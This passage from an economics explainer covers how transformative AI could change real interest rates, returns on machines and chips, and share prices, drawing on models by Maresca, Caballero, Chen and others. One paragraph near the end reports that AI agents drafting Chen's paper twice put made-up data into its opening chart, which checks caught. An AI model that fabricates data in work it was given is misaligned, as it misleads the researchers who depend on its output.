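But if some essential tasks always require humans, machines eventually become so plentiful that an extra one adds almost nothing. With a fixed investment rate of 20%, the return would fall below zero. Savers who could choose how much to invest would stop adding machines earlier, when the return only just made up for waiting.

Critics mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. AI has improved much faster than computers did in the past. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites an estimate by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that US output of AI services, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. But if Jones and Tonetti are right, the return depends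 on how soon machines can do the tasks they can't do yet, such as calming a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building, much more than on how quickly they improve at the tasks they already do.

The return on capital also depends on which tasks stay human. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which people value but could do without. He puts energy, food and science in the first group and suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps judging court cases for the second. Once AI can in principle do everything, firms automate all the bottleneck work, because its price would otherwise rise without limit. Output then grows in proportion to computing power, and each unit of computing earns the same amount however much of it there is. People could keep running hotels without lowering that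 return. In Jones and Tonetti's model, permanently human tasks do lower it, because every task is a bottleneck.

### If machines also do the research

The AK model holds A fixed, but if machines also invent better machines, A rises and so does the return on capital. If A starts at 33% and grows by 5% a year, it reaches 55% after ten years, which leaves a return of 49% after depreciation. Growth also speeds up. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

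The outcome is less clear if machines do all the research but production still needs people. Ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek use one economy-wide estimate in which doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about a quarter. An economy that is a quarter richer can't double its research effort again, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. With population growth of 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technological growth from 0.33% to 0.5%, and the Ramsey rule implies that the return on capital would rise by a fraction of a percentage point.

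There could still be a burst of rapid progress first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. This capacity has been doubling every ten months. The estimates for chip and software research are also much more favourable than those for the whole economy, so progress in those fields might speed up further progress. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further, treating full automation of research as enough for a growth explosion even if production still needs people. Trammell and Korinek think this depends on whether many AI researchers can usefully work at the same time and whether they need data that only a growing economy can provide.

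Explosive growth is easier to reach when machines do much of both production and research. Korinek and Suh derive a threshold for this case. With Jones and Tonetti's value for how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth explodes once the automated share of research is more than three times the share of production that people still do. If machines do half of all research, they must also do more than 83% of production, and if they do all the research, they must do more than 67%. This version of the model has no weak links, so the true threshold could be much higher. Korinek and Suh also expect that scarce natural resources would eventually stop the explosion.

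### Scarce energy and chips

Machines need energy and minerals, and if these are limited, each new machine has less to work with. Suppose natural resources always receive 10% of income. If technology stays the same, each doubling of the number of machines then lowers what a machine earns by about 7%. Its earnings halve after ten doublings, when there are about a thousand times as many machines. If resources receive 5%, slightly more than their present share, halving those earnings takes about a million times as many machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the return eventually falls until it only just compensates savers for waiting, but growth could be very fast for decades before that.

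This calculation assumes that firms can replace energy with other inputs fairly easily, but over a few years they often can't. A data centre without a grid connection earns nothing, however good its chips are, and the income goes to whoever has power to sell. But sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses. Energy shortages could therefore hold returns down while people build power stations, and again in the very distant future, but they are a poor reason to expect low returns throughout an AI boom.

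A shortage of chips, by contrast, would benefit the people who own them. Korinek and Suh consider what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks but hardly any of the necessary chips exist. At first, a chip earns as much as the workers it could replace, and all new investment goes into chips. Once there are enough to replace everyone who did those tasks, the return on chips falls steeply until it equals the return on other capital. Korinek and Suh accept that building enough chips could take a long time.

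### Slow construction

So far, a saver's money has turned into a working machine immediately. In reality, factories and power stations take years to build, and the money earns nothing in the meantime. If the buyer pays at the start and all machines take equally long to build, the 27% return from the first example falls as follows:

| Construction time | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| 1 year | 21% |
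| 2 years | 17.5% |
| 3 years | 15% |

The delay reduces the return for as long as it lasts, but it benefits people who already own running machines. With a two-year wait, buyers will pay 42% more for a finished machine than it costs to order a new one. A buyer at that price also earns 17.5%, so the whole benefit goes to whoever owned the machine before the price rose.

### When last year's machines lose value

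A machine loses value partly through wear and partly because better ones come on sale. The full formula for its return separates the two:

return = rental income/price − depreciation + price change

Depreciation here means only physical wear, and the price change is the yearly rise or fall in the price of an identical machine without wear.

The $10,000 AI chip in the earlier example brought in $6,000 in its first year and lost 40% of its value. Ordinary technical progress could explain most of that loss. For decades, chipmakers have roughly doubled the efficiency of their chips every 18 months. If the computing power that $10,000 buys doubles at the same pace, it grows by 59% in a year, and last year's chip loses 37% of its price. If another 3% of chips break down each year, that accounts for the rest, and the owner's return is 60% − 3% − 37%, or 20%. If progress is faster than the owner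 expected, the same chip can lose money:

| Time for computing power per dollar to double | Fall in an old chip's price over a year | Return if the chip brings in $6,000 | Income a buyer needs to earn 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 29% | 28% | $5,200 |
| 18 months | 37% | 20% | $6,000 |
| 12 months | 50% | 7% | $7,300 |
| 9 months | 60% | −3% | $8,300 |

Someone who bought a chip before progress sped up to the pace in the last row loses 3%. Buyers of the next generation know that their chips will soon be out of date too, so they invest only if they expect $8,300 in the first year. If demand for AI is strong enough to produce that income, new chips earn 20% over the same period in which old ones lose money.

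Company accounts can understate such losses at first. A firm that spreads the cost of its chips evenly over six years records a 17% loss in value in the first year. At the 18-month pace, the chips lose about 40%, so the firm overstates its early profits. Resale prices can hold up longer when chips are scarce, because customers who can't get new ones will pay well for old ones.

Better software affects chip owners differently, because they can run it on the chips they already have. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. Each chip can therefore do more, while the price of what it does falls. Owners gain if customers respond by using much more AI, and so far customers seem to have done so. According to Korinek and McKelvey's figures, spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, even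 though each dollar produced far more than the year before.

Trammell expects faster progress to make capital in general go out of date sooner. He also points out that complicated equipment, such as a computer, loses its value faster than simple equipment, such as a footstool.

### Returns in machines and returns in consumer goods

Falling machine prices also affect the interest rate. Korinek, who sets the safe rate equal to A minus wear, expects the price of machine-made goods to keep falling if AI development goes well, while human work remains scarce. The 27% rate in the first example is then a return measured in machines. Savers care about what they can consume, and their return measured in consumption is lower than 27% because each machine can be exchanged for less consumption every year.

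Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human labor, but consumer goods still require people. If a third of the income from making consumer goods goes to machines, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, with γ at 1, the stock of machines grows by 26% a year. Consumption grows by only 9%, because the number of workers stays the same, and the price of a machine in terms of consumer goods falls by nearly 18% a year. The owner's return is therefore 27% minus nearly 18%, or about 10%, the same return the Ramsey rule gives for consumption growth of 9%.

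If machines were even worse substitutes for people in making consumer goods, consumption could grow only as fast as workers' productivity. If productivity grew 2% a year, the real interest rate would be 3%, even while the number of machines doubled every few years. TIPS yields would reflect that 3% and would not reveal the boom in machines.

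## Why might interest rates stay low even if growth takes off?

The real interest rate can stay at 3% during a boom in machines if consumption grows slowly. It might also stay low when consumption soars, because the people who lend may not be the people who get rich, and the lenders may save out of fear. The Ramsey rule leaves out this possibility because it treats society as one household.

Even in ordinary times, the rule predicts rates that are too high. The simplest models can explain why investors want about six percentage points more return from shares than from safe loans only if γ is ten or more. With γ at 10, impatience at 1% and consumption growth of 2%, the full formula gives a real rate of about 19%. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, according to Chow and colleagues. Economists call this the risk-free rate puzzle. *Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* (2026)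 resolves it by letting people differ in how impatient they are, which strengthens precautionary saving.

Some of the public debate is about inflation instead. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US central bank, and the economist Stephen Miran think AI will push down production costs and inflation, according to Christensen and Rudebusch. Lower expected inflation would reduce nominal rates but not real ones. Warsh also expects that the rush to build data centres will raise measured prices over the next year, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*.

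### The people who lend may not get rich

Caleb Maresca of New York University argues in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) that real rates could fall. In his model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium widens from 6% to over 20%, so investors expect shares to return more than 20% a year.

The safe rate is so low because many people in the model live on wages and can save only in safe assets, not risky capital. AI takes over their work, so they expect to consume less even though the economy produces far more. They save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (Maresca, quoted by Blockworks), and accept a return of zero or less to have something to live on later.

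Suppose workers account for 60% of consumption and owners for the rest. Total consumption grows by 11% a year, but workers' consumption shrinks by 3% a year. After ten years, workers consume about a quarter less than they did at the start, and owners consume six times as much as they did. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of −2% for workers and about 21% for owners. At any rate in between, workers would like to lend and owners would like to borrow.

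If nothing stood in the way, workers would lend to owners, giving up some consumption now and getting it back later from the owners' gains, until both groups' consumption grew by 11% a year. The interest rate would then be 12%, as in an economy with a single household. Unequal gains therefore produce a low rate only if something also stops owners from borrowing at zero to buy assets that return over 20%.

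Interest rates could stay low if risk discourages owners of capital from borrowing to buy more. They already hold nearly all of the economy's risky capital, and an owner who borrowed heavily could lose everything if AI disappointed. But the risk would have to be very large. If owners expect their consumption to grow by 11% a year and γ is 1, they will refuse to borrow at a zero interest rate only if the standard deviation of that growth is about 35%, compared with a typical 2% for total consumption in ordinary times. Less risk is needed if γ is higher, and limits on how much banks will lend against risky assets could also hold borrowing down.

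Unequal access to markets is a standard assumption in finance. *Asset Pricing in a Low Rate Environment* (Azinovic, Cole and Kubler, 2023) uses two types of household, only one of which can trade risk freely, to explain safe rates below the growth rate without any AI. Maresca's model relies much more on this assumption. Yet anyone with a brokerage account can buy an index fund, and a worker whose shares rise when AI takes his job has less reason to buy bonds. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) contains a similar household, which consumes less as output rises because it cannot buy shares in the leading AI firms. Once it can buy them, most of the effect on asset prices disappears. Governments could also weaken the effect by taxing owners and paying workers an income that grew with the economy.

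### Saving for fear of losing a wage

A small chance of a large drop in consumption is enough to make a worker save more, even if she doesn't expect to become poorer. Suppose a household consumes 100 this year and will consume 105 next year if its earner keeps her job. If she were certain to keep it, the real rate would be 11% with γ at 2 and ρ at 1%. But if there is a 2% chance that she loses her job to AI and the household can consume only 40, an extra dollar in that case would be worth more than six times as much to the household as it is now. The rate that keeps the household from saving more then drops to just below zero.

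Fear of job loss can easily cancel the effect of a moderate boom on interest rates, but it would have to be widespread to cancel the effect of explosive growth. If consumption rises by 30% for everyone who keeps a job, the interest rate is 71% when there is no risk of disastrous job loss. A 2% chance of such a loss lowers the rate only to 43%, and the chance would have to be about 7% every year to lower it to zero.

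These calculations also leave out what happens to the extra savings. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares two standard models that differ on this point. In Mark Huggett's model, people can lend only to one another, so every saver needs a borrower. If fear makes everyone want to save, the interest rate falls until they stop trying to. S. Rao Aiyagari's model adds firms, so households can also put their savings into machines. The interest rate then equals what an extra machine earns after depreciation, and saving lowers it only by making machines more plentiful.

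Lowering the return on machines takes a lot of saving. In an economy where a third of income goes to the owners of machines, and machines earn 5% after 6% depreciation, people would need 61% more machines to bring the return down to 2%. In the AK economy, where machines do all the work, no amount of saving lowers the return. If workers there could buy machines with a guaranteed 27% return, none would lend at zero interest, however frightened they were. Precautionary saving can push the safe rate far below the return on machines only if machines are risky or workers can't buy them.

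Risk to the whole economy can also do a lot to keep interest rates low. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates long-term growth of about 7% a year, with great uncertainty. In its scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative output growth by 2030. The model separates people's dislike of risk from their wish for steady consumption, which the simplest models combine in γ. Its setting for steady consumption corresponds to a γ of 1, so five extra percentage points of certain growth would raise the risk-free rate by five points. Because of the risk, the rate rises by only about half a point, while the equity premium rises by about three points.

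*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the bond manager PIMCO, suggests that precautionary saving and healthier public finances may lower real rates over the medium term. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields mostly fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, but they did not find that greater uncertainty about growth explained the falls. Their calculation uses a single household, though, so it may miss the effect of workers fearing for their jobs, which they can do even when nobody doubts that the economy will grow.

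### When the winners save most of their gains

Saving by capital owners may also hold rates down. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Ricardo Caballero of MIT assumes that capital owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. AI capital does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to owners and total saving rises. The extra saving lowers the return that investors require, which makes high share prices easier to sustain. Because AI capital replaces labour, its return also falls more slowly than usual as firms add more of it.

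In Caballero's first version, high valuations could be rational but fragile, lasting only while investors expected others to keep believing in them. In the June 2026 version, rational investors never start the boom. The economy can settle with little capital or with a lot, and only a period of excessive optimism moves it from one state to the other. Investors overvalue AI firms, which makes it profitable to build more AI capital. The real interest rate then rises because owners have to put off consumption to pay for the construction.

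In Caballero's model, the outcome of a boom depends on when share prices fall. If they fall too early, the economy slides back to where it began. If they fall after the capital stock has passed a threshold, the machines remain and their owners are rich enough to keep replacing them. Interest rates, which were high during the boom, then end up lower than before it, and wages end up higher.

Some arithmetic shows why the order matters. If workers save nothing, all new machines must come out of the income that existing machines earn. With s for the share of that income that owners reinvest, including what they spend on replacing worn-out machines, the return on capital after wear is

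r = (g + δ)/s − δ

where g is the growth rate of the capital stock and δ is now the share that wears out each year. With growth at 2% and wear at 6%, the return is 10% if owners reinvest half of their gross income and 4% if they reinvest 80%. At 30% growth, reinvesting 80% gives a return of 39%. Even owners who reinvested everything would earn 30%. A savings glut among the rich can explain low returns once growth has slowed again, but it can't produce them while the capital stock is exploding, unless workers also save heavily.

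Caballero's mechanism lowers the interest rate only if the new saving outweighs the new demand for capital. In Yango's model, AI raises firms' demand for capital and so raises all returns, most of all the return on AI capital, whereas an ageing population saves more and pushes returns down. Yango proves that these opposite effects do not depend on what is assumed about households' preferences. The saving response also affects growth. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds.

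### New goods, habits and short-sighted households

Paul Scanlon and Philip Trammell, among others, have argued that new products can keep extra spending valuable as people get richer. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), Nicholas Decker gives the example of television. If future televisions cost the same but are much better, a dollar buys more enjoyment later than now, so people might save more and interest rates might fall.

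Better quality alone lowers interest rates only if γ is below 1. Suppose everything a household buys becomes twice as good at the same price. Each extra dollar then buys goods that are twice as good, but the household is already better off and needs them less. When γ is 1, the two effects cancel. When γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the household as before, which pushes interest rates up. When γ is 0.5, it is worth 41% more.

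The argument is stronger for goods that meet needs nothing else can. A treatment that added ten healthy years of life would give even a very rich person a reason to want more money. But such goods would have to keep arriving very quickly. With γ at 1, ten years of 30% growth would normally cut the value of an extra dollar by more than 90%. For the real rate to stay at 3%, an extra dollar would have to keep more than four-fifths of its value over that decade. Past growth also brought new goods, such as antibiotics and air travel, so estimates of γ from past data already include some of this effect. AI would have to create important new goods faster, relative to growth, than earlier technologies did.

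Habits have a less certain effect. If people judge their consumption entirely against what others consumed last year, growth makes them feel less rich than it otherwise would. With γ at 2, 30% growth then gives a real rate of 31% instead of 61%, which is still high.

In another common version, people care only about what they consume above a customary minimum. Suppose someone consumes 100 and is used to 80. If his consumption will rise to 130 next year, the part he cares about grows from 20 to 50, and he wants to borrow more eagerly than the Ramsey rule implies. If it will fall to 90, that part halves to 10, and with γ at 1 an extra dollar becomes twice as valuable to him. Such habits raise interest rates when people expect a boom and lower them when people fear a loss.

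Rates may also stay low because most households aren't thinking about AI. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* makes this case against Chow and colleagues. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) An investor who expects transformative AI soon gains little from betting on it, because by the time the bet pays off he will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. He may spend more now instead, but something like tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save to move world interest rates.

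Households' failure to think about the future best explains low rates in the years before a boom. Once firms are borrowing huge sums to build machines, rates can rise whether or not households have thought ahead. A trader who expects rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back more cheaply when rates go up. Long-term bonds lose so much value when rates rise that the trader could make a profit well before money stopped mattering. But the trader may have to wait years for rates to rise, and could run out of money first.

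### Racing to own capital before AI arrives

Maresca argued that AI could push the safe rate to zero, but a year earlier he had reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that paper, he assumes that AI will one day take over all human work and raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn will then go to whoever controls the AI workers. Households don't know when this will happen, but they know that the more capital they own when it does, the more AI workers they will get.

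A parameter λ sets how much wealth matters. At zero, every household gets an equal share of the AI workers. At 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more of them, and higher values favour the rich more strongly. Maresca takes the chance of AI arriving in each year from the forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra and of the prediction site Metaculus, whose users expect it sooner. These are the real interest rates in the first year:

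| Weight of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Without a race, the prospect of growth raises long-term rates but barely changes the one-year rate, which more than triples with the race. Suppose a household owns machines worth $100, and control of its share of the AI workers would be worth $250 to it today if AI arrived next year. With λ at 1, one more dollar of machines would bring it 1% more AI workers, worth $2.50. If AI has a 3% chance of arriving next year, the chance of getting those extra workers is worth 7.5 cents. A machine that earns 3% is then as attractive as a loan at 10.5%, so nobody will lend for less.

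As a result, households start by saving about 80% of output. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first five to twelve years. As machines pile up, each one earns less, but the interest rate stays high because households still want machines to gain AI workers. All households end up with the same share because they began with equal wealth and saved equally. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. He accepts that savings rates of 80% are extreme.

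The high interest rate depends on the assumption that only machines, not bonds, count towards a household's share of the AI workers. If all wealth counted, bonds would secure a share just as machines do, so lenders would no longer need extra interest. The bond rate would then follow the return on machines, which falls as households save. The rule for sharing out AI workers also stands in for whatever markets or politics would really do, and the total number of AI workers is fixed. If firms could build as many as people wanted, households would have less reason to compete for them.

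In both of Maresca's models, people save because they fear losing their wages to AI. In the 2025 model, every household can buy capital, so savers want to buy machines, and bonds must pay high interest to attract them. In the 2026 model, workers can't buy risky capital, so they put their savings into safe bonds, which holds interest rates down. AI also makes every household richer in the 2025 model, but it makes workers poorer in the 2026 model. According to Blockworks, Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

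Many households own shares through their pensions, but someone who may lose her job next year has reason to keep spare cash in a bank, even if she is free to buy shares. The safe interest rate is more likely to fall if the people who most fear AI have small savings they may soon need, and more likely to rise if they are professionals with money to invest for decades.

### Which assumption decides the direction?

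| Mechanism | What has to be true | Safe real rate | Return on risky capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared boom (Ramsey rule) | Everyone's consumption rises together, with little risk | Rises steeply | Rises with it |
| Workers shut out of risky assets (Maresca, 2026) | Lenders become poorer, and risk or credit limits stop owners from borrowing more | Falls to near zero | Rises; equity premium above 20% |
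| Race for capital (Maresca, 2025) | Capital brings a claim on AI workers and bonds do not | Rises to 10–16% | Falls as machines accumulate |
| Savings glut (Caballero) | Owners save a larger share as they get richer, and growth slows again | Rises in the boom, lower afterwards | High in the boom, lower afterwards |
| Fear of job loss | Workers can't insure their wages, and machines are risky or out of their reach | Falls | Equity premium widens |
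| Fast but very uncertain growth (Wachter and Wachter) | Risk grows along with expected growth | Rises by half a point | Equity premium rises by three points |
| New goods | An extra dollar stays nearly as useful as people get richer, and machines become less profitable as savings grow | Little change, or a fall | Held down by extra saving |
| Short-sighted households | Few people change their saving before the boom | Little change until investment takes off | Rises once machines earn more |

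## What would happen to share prices?

Explosive growth would raise companies' profits, but it could still lower their share prices. Investors who expected to be rich by the time the profits arrived would not pay much for them now. The price depends mainly on γ, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and on whether the profits go to firms whose shares people already own.

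### Larger profits, more heavily discounted

Take a share whose dividend grows at the same rate as the economy, g, and leave out risk for now. Its price is P = D/(r − g), where D is the yearly dividend, and the Ramsey rule gives the interest rate as r = ρ + γg. Together they give the price-dividend ratio, which is the number of years' dividends that a buyer pays for the share:

P/D = 1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

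With ρ at 1%, the ratio takes these values:

| Growth per year | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 125 | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 5% | 200 | 100 | 29 | 17 |
| 10% | No finite price | 100 | 17 | 9 |
| 30% | No finite price | 100 | 6 | 3 |

When γ is 1, the effects of higher interest rates and higher dividends on the share price cancel out. If a boom makes a future dividend ten times as large, each dollar of it is worth a tenth as much to the person who receives it, so the share price is 100 times the annual dividend at any growth rate.

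With γ at 2, the higher interest rate outweighs the faster growth in dividends. News that growth was about to jump from 2% to 30% would cut the price of a share with a $1 dividend from $33 to about $3. Anyone who bought at $3 would earn 31% a year in dividends while the price rose by another 30% a year, but someone who had paid $33 would have to wait about eight years for the price to recover. If people instead learned today that growth would jump in ten years, the price would immediately drop to about $11. If they saw only a 10% chance of an immediate jump, it would drop by about 9%.

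When γ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices, but the formula soon stops working as growth increases. At γ = 0.9 and 10% growth, dividends grow exactly as fast as investors discount them, so the present value of all future dividends is infinite.

The direction therefore depends on whether γ is above or below 1. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists often choose values above 1, while financial economists typically choose values below 1. They cite an estimate from homeowners' mortgage choices that implies a γ of 10, at which good news about growth would make share prices fall steeply. (One sentence in their 2023 draft reverses the condition, but this example and the formula agree that prices fall when γ is above 1.)

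A risk of extinction lowers share prices whatever γ is, because it adds δ, the yearly probability of extinction, to the denominator of the fraction. With γ at 1, a yearly risk of 1% cuts the price-dividend ratio from 100 to 50.

The price-dividend ratio can fall because dividends rise, even if share prices stay the same. In the fully automated economy described earlier, the return on machines rises from 5% to 27%. With γ at 2 and ρ at 1%, the owners of $100 worth of machines take out $3 a year before automation and $14 afterwards, and reinvest the rest. The price-dividend ratio drops from 33 to 7, but the machines still cost $100, so the shares of a firm that owns only those machines are still worth $100 in total. Shares lose value when people expect to be much richer later but firms can't yet pay out more.

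Risk lowers the safe rate, because people save more as a precaution, but it also leads investors to demand a premium for holding shares. Suppose γ is 2 and growth averages 30% with a standard deviation of 20%. The safe rate then falls from 61% to 49%, as calculated earlier, and the premium is about eight points. Investors therefore discount dividends at 57%, and the price-dividend ratio is 3.7 instead of 3.2. The premium could be far larger if a few owners had to bear most of the risk, as in Maresca's 2026 model.

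### Who gets the profits?

The formula assumes that dividends on existing shares grow as fast as the economy. They might not, because the profits from AI could go to firms that the public can't invest in, to firms that don't exist yet, to governments or to customers.

If investors expect an unlisted company to build transformative AI, an index of listed companies might not reflect that expectation. In 2023, Chow and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI, whose shares the public could not buy. OpenAI also limited its investors' profits at the time, and other AI developers might promise to give away any profits above a certain level. A government could nationalise a firm whose technology became that powerful.

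Competition can pass the gains to customers. Suppose AI cuts the cost of drafting a contract from $1,000 to $10. If every law firm can rent the same AI, they will undercut one another until they charge little more than $10. Clients save almost $990 on each contract, and the law firms' shareholders may end up with less than before.

New firms can take business from existing ones even while total profits grow rapidly. Suppose total profits grow as fast as the economy, but each year new firms capture 3% of the profits that existing firms would have earned. If γ is 1, this adds three percentage points to the denominator, and the price-dividend ratio of existing shares falls from 100 to 25, however fast the economy grows.

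That calculation assumes that the people who own the old firms also own the new ones. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) studies what happens when they don't. In its model, innovation reduces the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. The innovators belong to later generations, so today's investors can't buy a stake in their firms in advance. In an earlier version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Panageas, Kogan and Garleanu, 2009), the new firms raise total output while taking business from the old ones.

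If existing investors know exactly how much they will lose, share prices need not fall. In the example above, if their consumption also grows three points more slowly than the economy, they have more reason to save, the interest rate is three points lower, and the ratio returns to 100. Uncertainty about how much innovation there will be does lower share prices. A burst of innovation reduces investors' wages and the value of their shares at the same time, so they want a higher return to hold shares in existing firms. Panageas and colleagues note that, for the same reason, investors will accept a lower return on shares in firms that would profit from the innovation.

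### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity*, by Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board, applies this idea to AI. In its model, a typical household invests in listed shares, while a group of "AI owners" holds founders' stakes and other AI capital that the household can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Listed AI firms' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

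The dividends of AI firms therefore rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those of other firms to 1.2 times. The household is also poorer, and with γ at 4 an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before. So the dividends of an AI share become about ten times as valuable to the household, and those of any other share about four times. The household is willing to pay for this protection in advance, as a homeowner pays for fire insurance. The protection is only partial, because the household mainly loses labour income and can't buy the private AI capital that would make up for it.

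The paper reports these price-dividend ratios, where the extinction risk is the chance that a singularity kills everyone:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% extinction risk | Other shares, 20% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

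With no chance of a singularity, all shares would have a price-dividend ratio of about 9.5. If the chance is 1% a year, the ratio for AI shares rises to twice that for other shares, because AI shares serve as insurance against a singularity. The risk of extinction narrows this gap, since investors benefit from the insurance only if they survive.

Almost all of the increase comes from the household's fear of becoming poorer. If its consumption instead rose by 50% along with everyone else's, the same model would give AI shares a ratio of about 9.1 and other shares 8.8 at a 1% yearly chance of a singularity. Both ratios are slightly lower than with no chance of a singularity, as the formula at the start of this section suggests for a γ of 4.

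The paper also gives a simple formula for these ratios, but it overstates them in the most interesting cases. The formula assumes that AI shares have the same ratio after a singularity as before. But AI firms that already pay 32% of dividends have less room to grow than firms that pay 15%, so their ratio should be lower. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the formula gives 17.5 instead of the exact 15.5, and at 1% it gives 76 instead of 26.5. The table uses the exact values.

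The model is more useful for explaining why AI shares might be expensive than for predicting prices in a real explosion. A 50% jump in consumption is only about a year and a half of explosive growth. If a singularity instead raises total consumption tenfold and halves the household's, the household in Chen's model values AI shares so highly that no finite price exists, unless the government taxes AI owners and gives the household some of the money. Chen also assumes the size of the household's loss. Real people who bought enough AI shares would lose less, so they would have less reason to pay a high price for more of them.

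AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the paper. They worked from Chen's outline and a set of tests he supplied, drafting, checking and revising the text in a loop. The checks twice caught made-up data in the opening chart. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen lists the errors that remained. The agents missed several relevant papers, including Korinek and Suh's, and they set consumption after extinction to zero when leaving it undefined would be better. A proposition about when households would want to block AI development is wrong unless extinction risk is left out, an error Chen blames on his own outline. The table of ratios does not depend on that proposition.

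### Railways and the internet

Shares in new technology have often soared and then collapsed, even when the technology succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that this can happen without investors making any mistakes.

In their model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, so a few small firms try it first. If one of them fails, its shareholders lose money but the economy is hardly affected. Investors can spread such risks across many firms, so they don't ask for much extra return, and the firms' shares are expensive. Good results then push the shares up further. But they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and after that any disappointment would make everybody poorer at once. Investors can't spread that risk, so they discount the firms' profits more heavily. Near the time of adoption,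 this can outweigh the good news and bring prices down.

The investors in the model never expect a crash. Most new technologies remain small, and on average their shares earn a fair return. The rise and fall appears only when historians look back at the technologies that succeeded.

Pástor and Veronesi compare the model with two US cases. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology firms, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. Its shares also became more closely tied to the rest of the economy. In 1997, a 1% move in other US shares typically came with a 1% move in the NASDAQ. By mid-2002, it came with a 2% move. Productivity growth then rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004.

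Railways are an even starker case. US track grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 miles in 1860, and trains were replacing canals and steamboats as the usual way to travel. Yet between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares lost 58% of their value, while other shares lost 34%. The price-dividend ratio of railway shares fell from 24.9 in 1846 to 6.5 in 1857. There were other reasons for the fall, including a banking panic in 1857, and the early data cover only a handful of railways. Still, the figures show that people could lose money on railway shares while the railways were expanding rapidly.

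It is less clear that rising risk explains such falls. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that prices crash only if the economy has to decide about adoption on one fixed date. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change the expected decision from no adoption to immediate adoption, and risk jumps. If firms can adopt the technology at any time, good news brings the expected date forward gradually. Risk then builds up slowly, and in the standard version of the model share prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had written that the fixed-date and flexible versions behaved much alike, but for the flexible one they reported only the ratio of share prices to the value of firms' capital, which falls because the capital grows faster than the price.

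Gutierrez and Ready also looked at profits. If rising risk had caused the internet crash, share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. Instead, the profitability of internet-era firms fell sharply along with their share prices, which suggests that investors had expected too much. They also tracked the shares held by five AI-focused investment funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together, although by one estimate about 70% of firms were already using AI. They conclude that if AI shares crash, growing adoption is unlikely to be the reason.

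Both papers set the safe interest rate to zero for simplicity, so neither includes the rise in interest rates that the Ramsey rule predicts. That rise was probably small for the internet and the railways, because neither made people expect to be twenty times richer within a decade. In an AI explosion, higher interest rates could be the main reason for share prices to fall, and they would affect all firms, including those with rising profits.

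### How exposed firms have fared since ChatGPT

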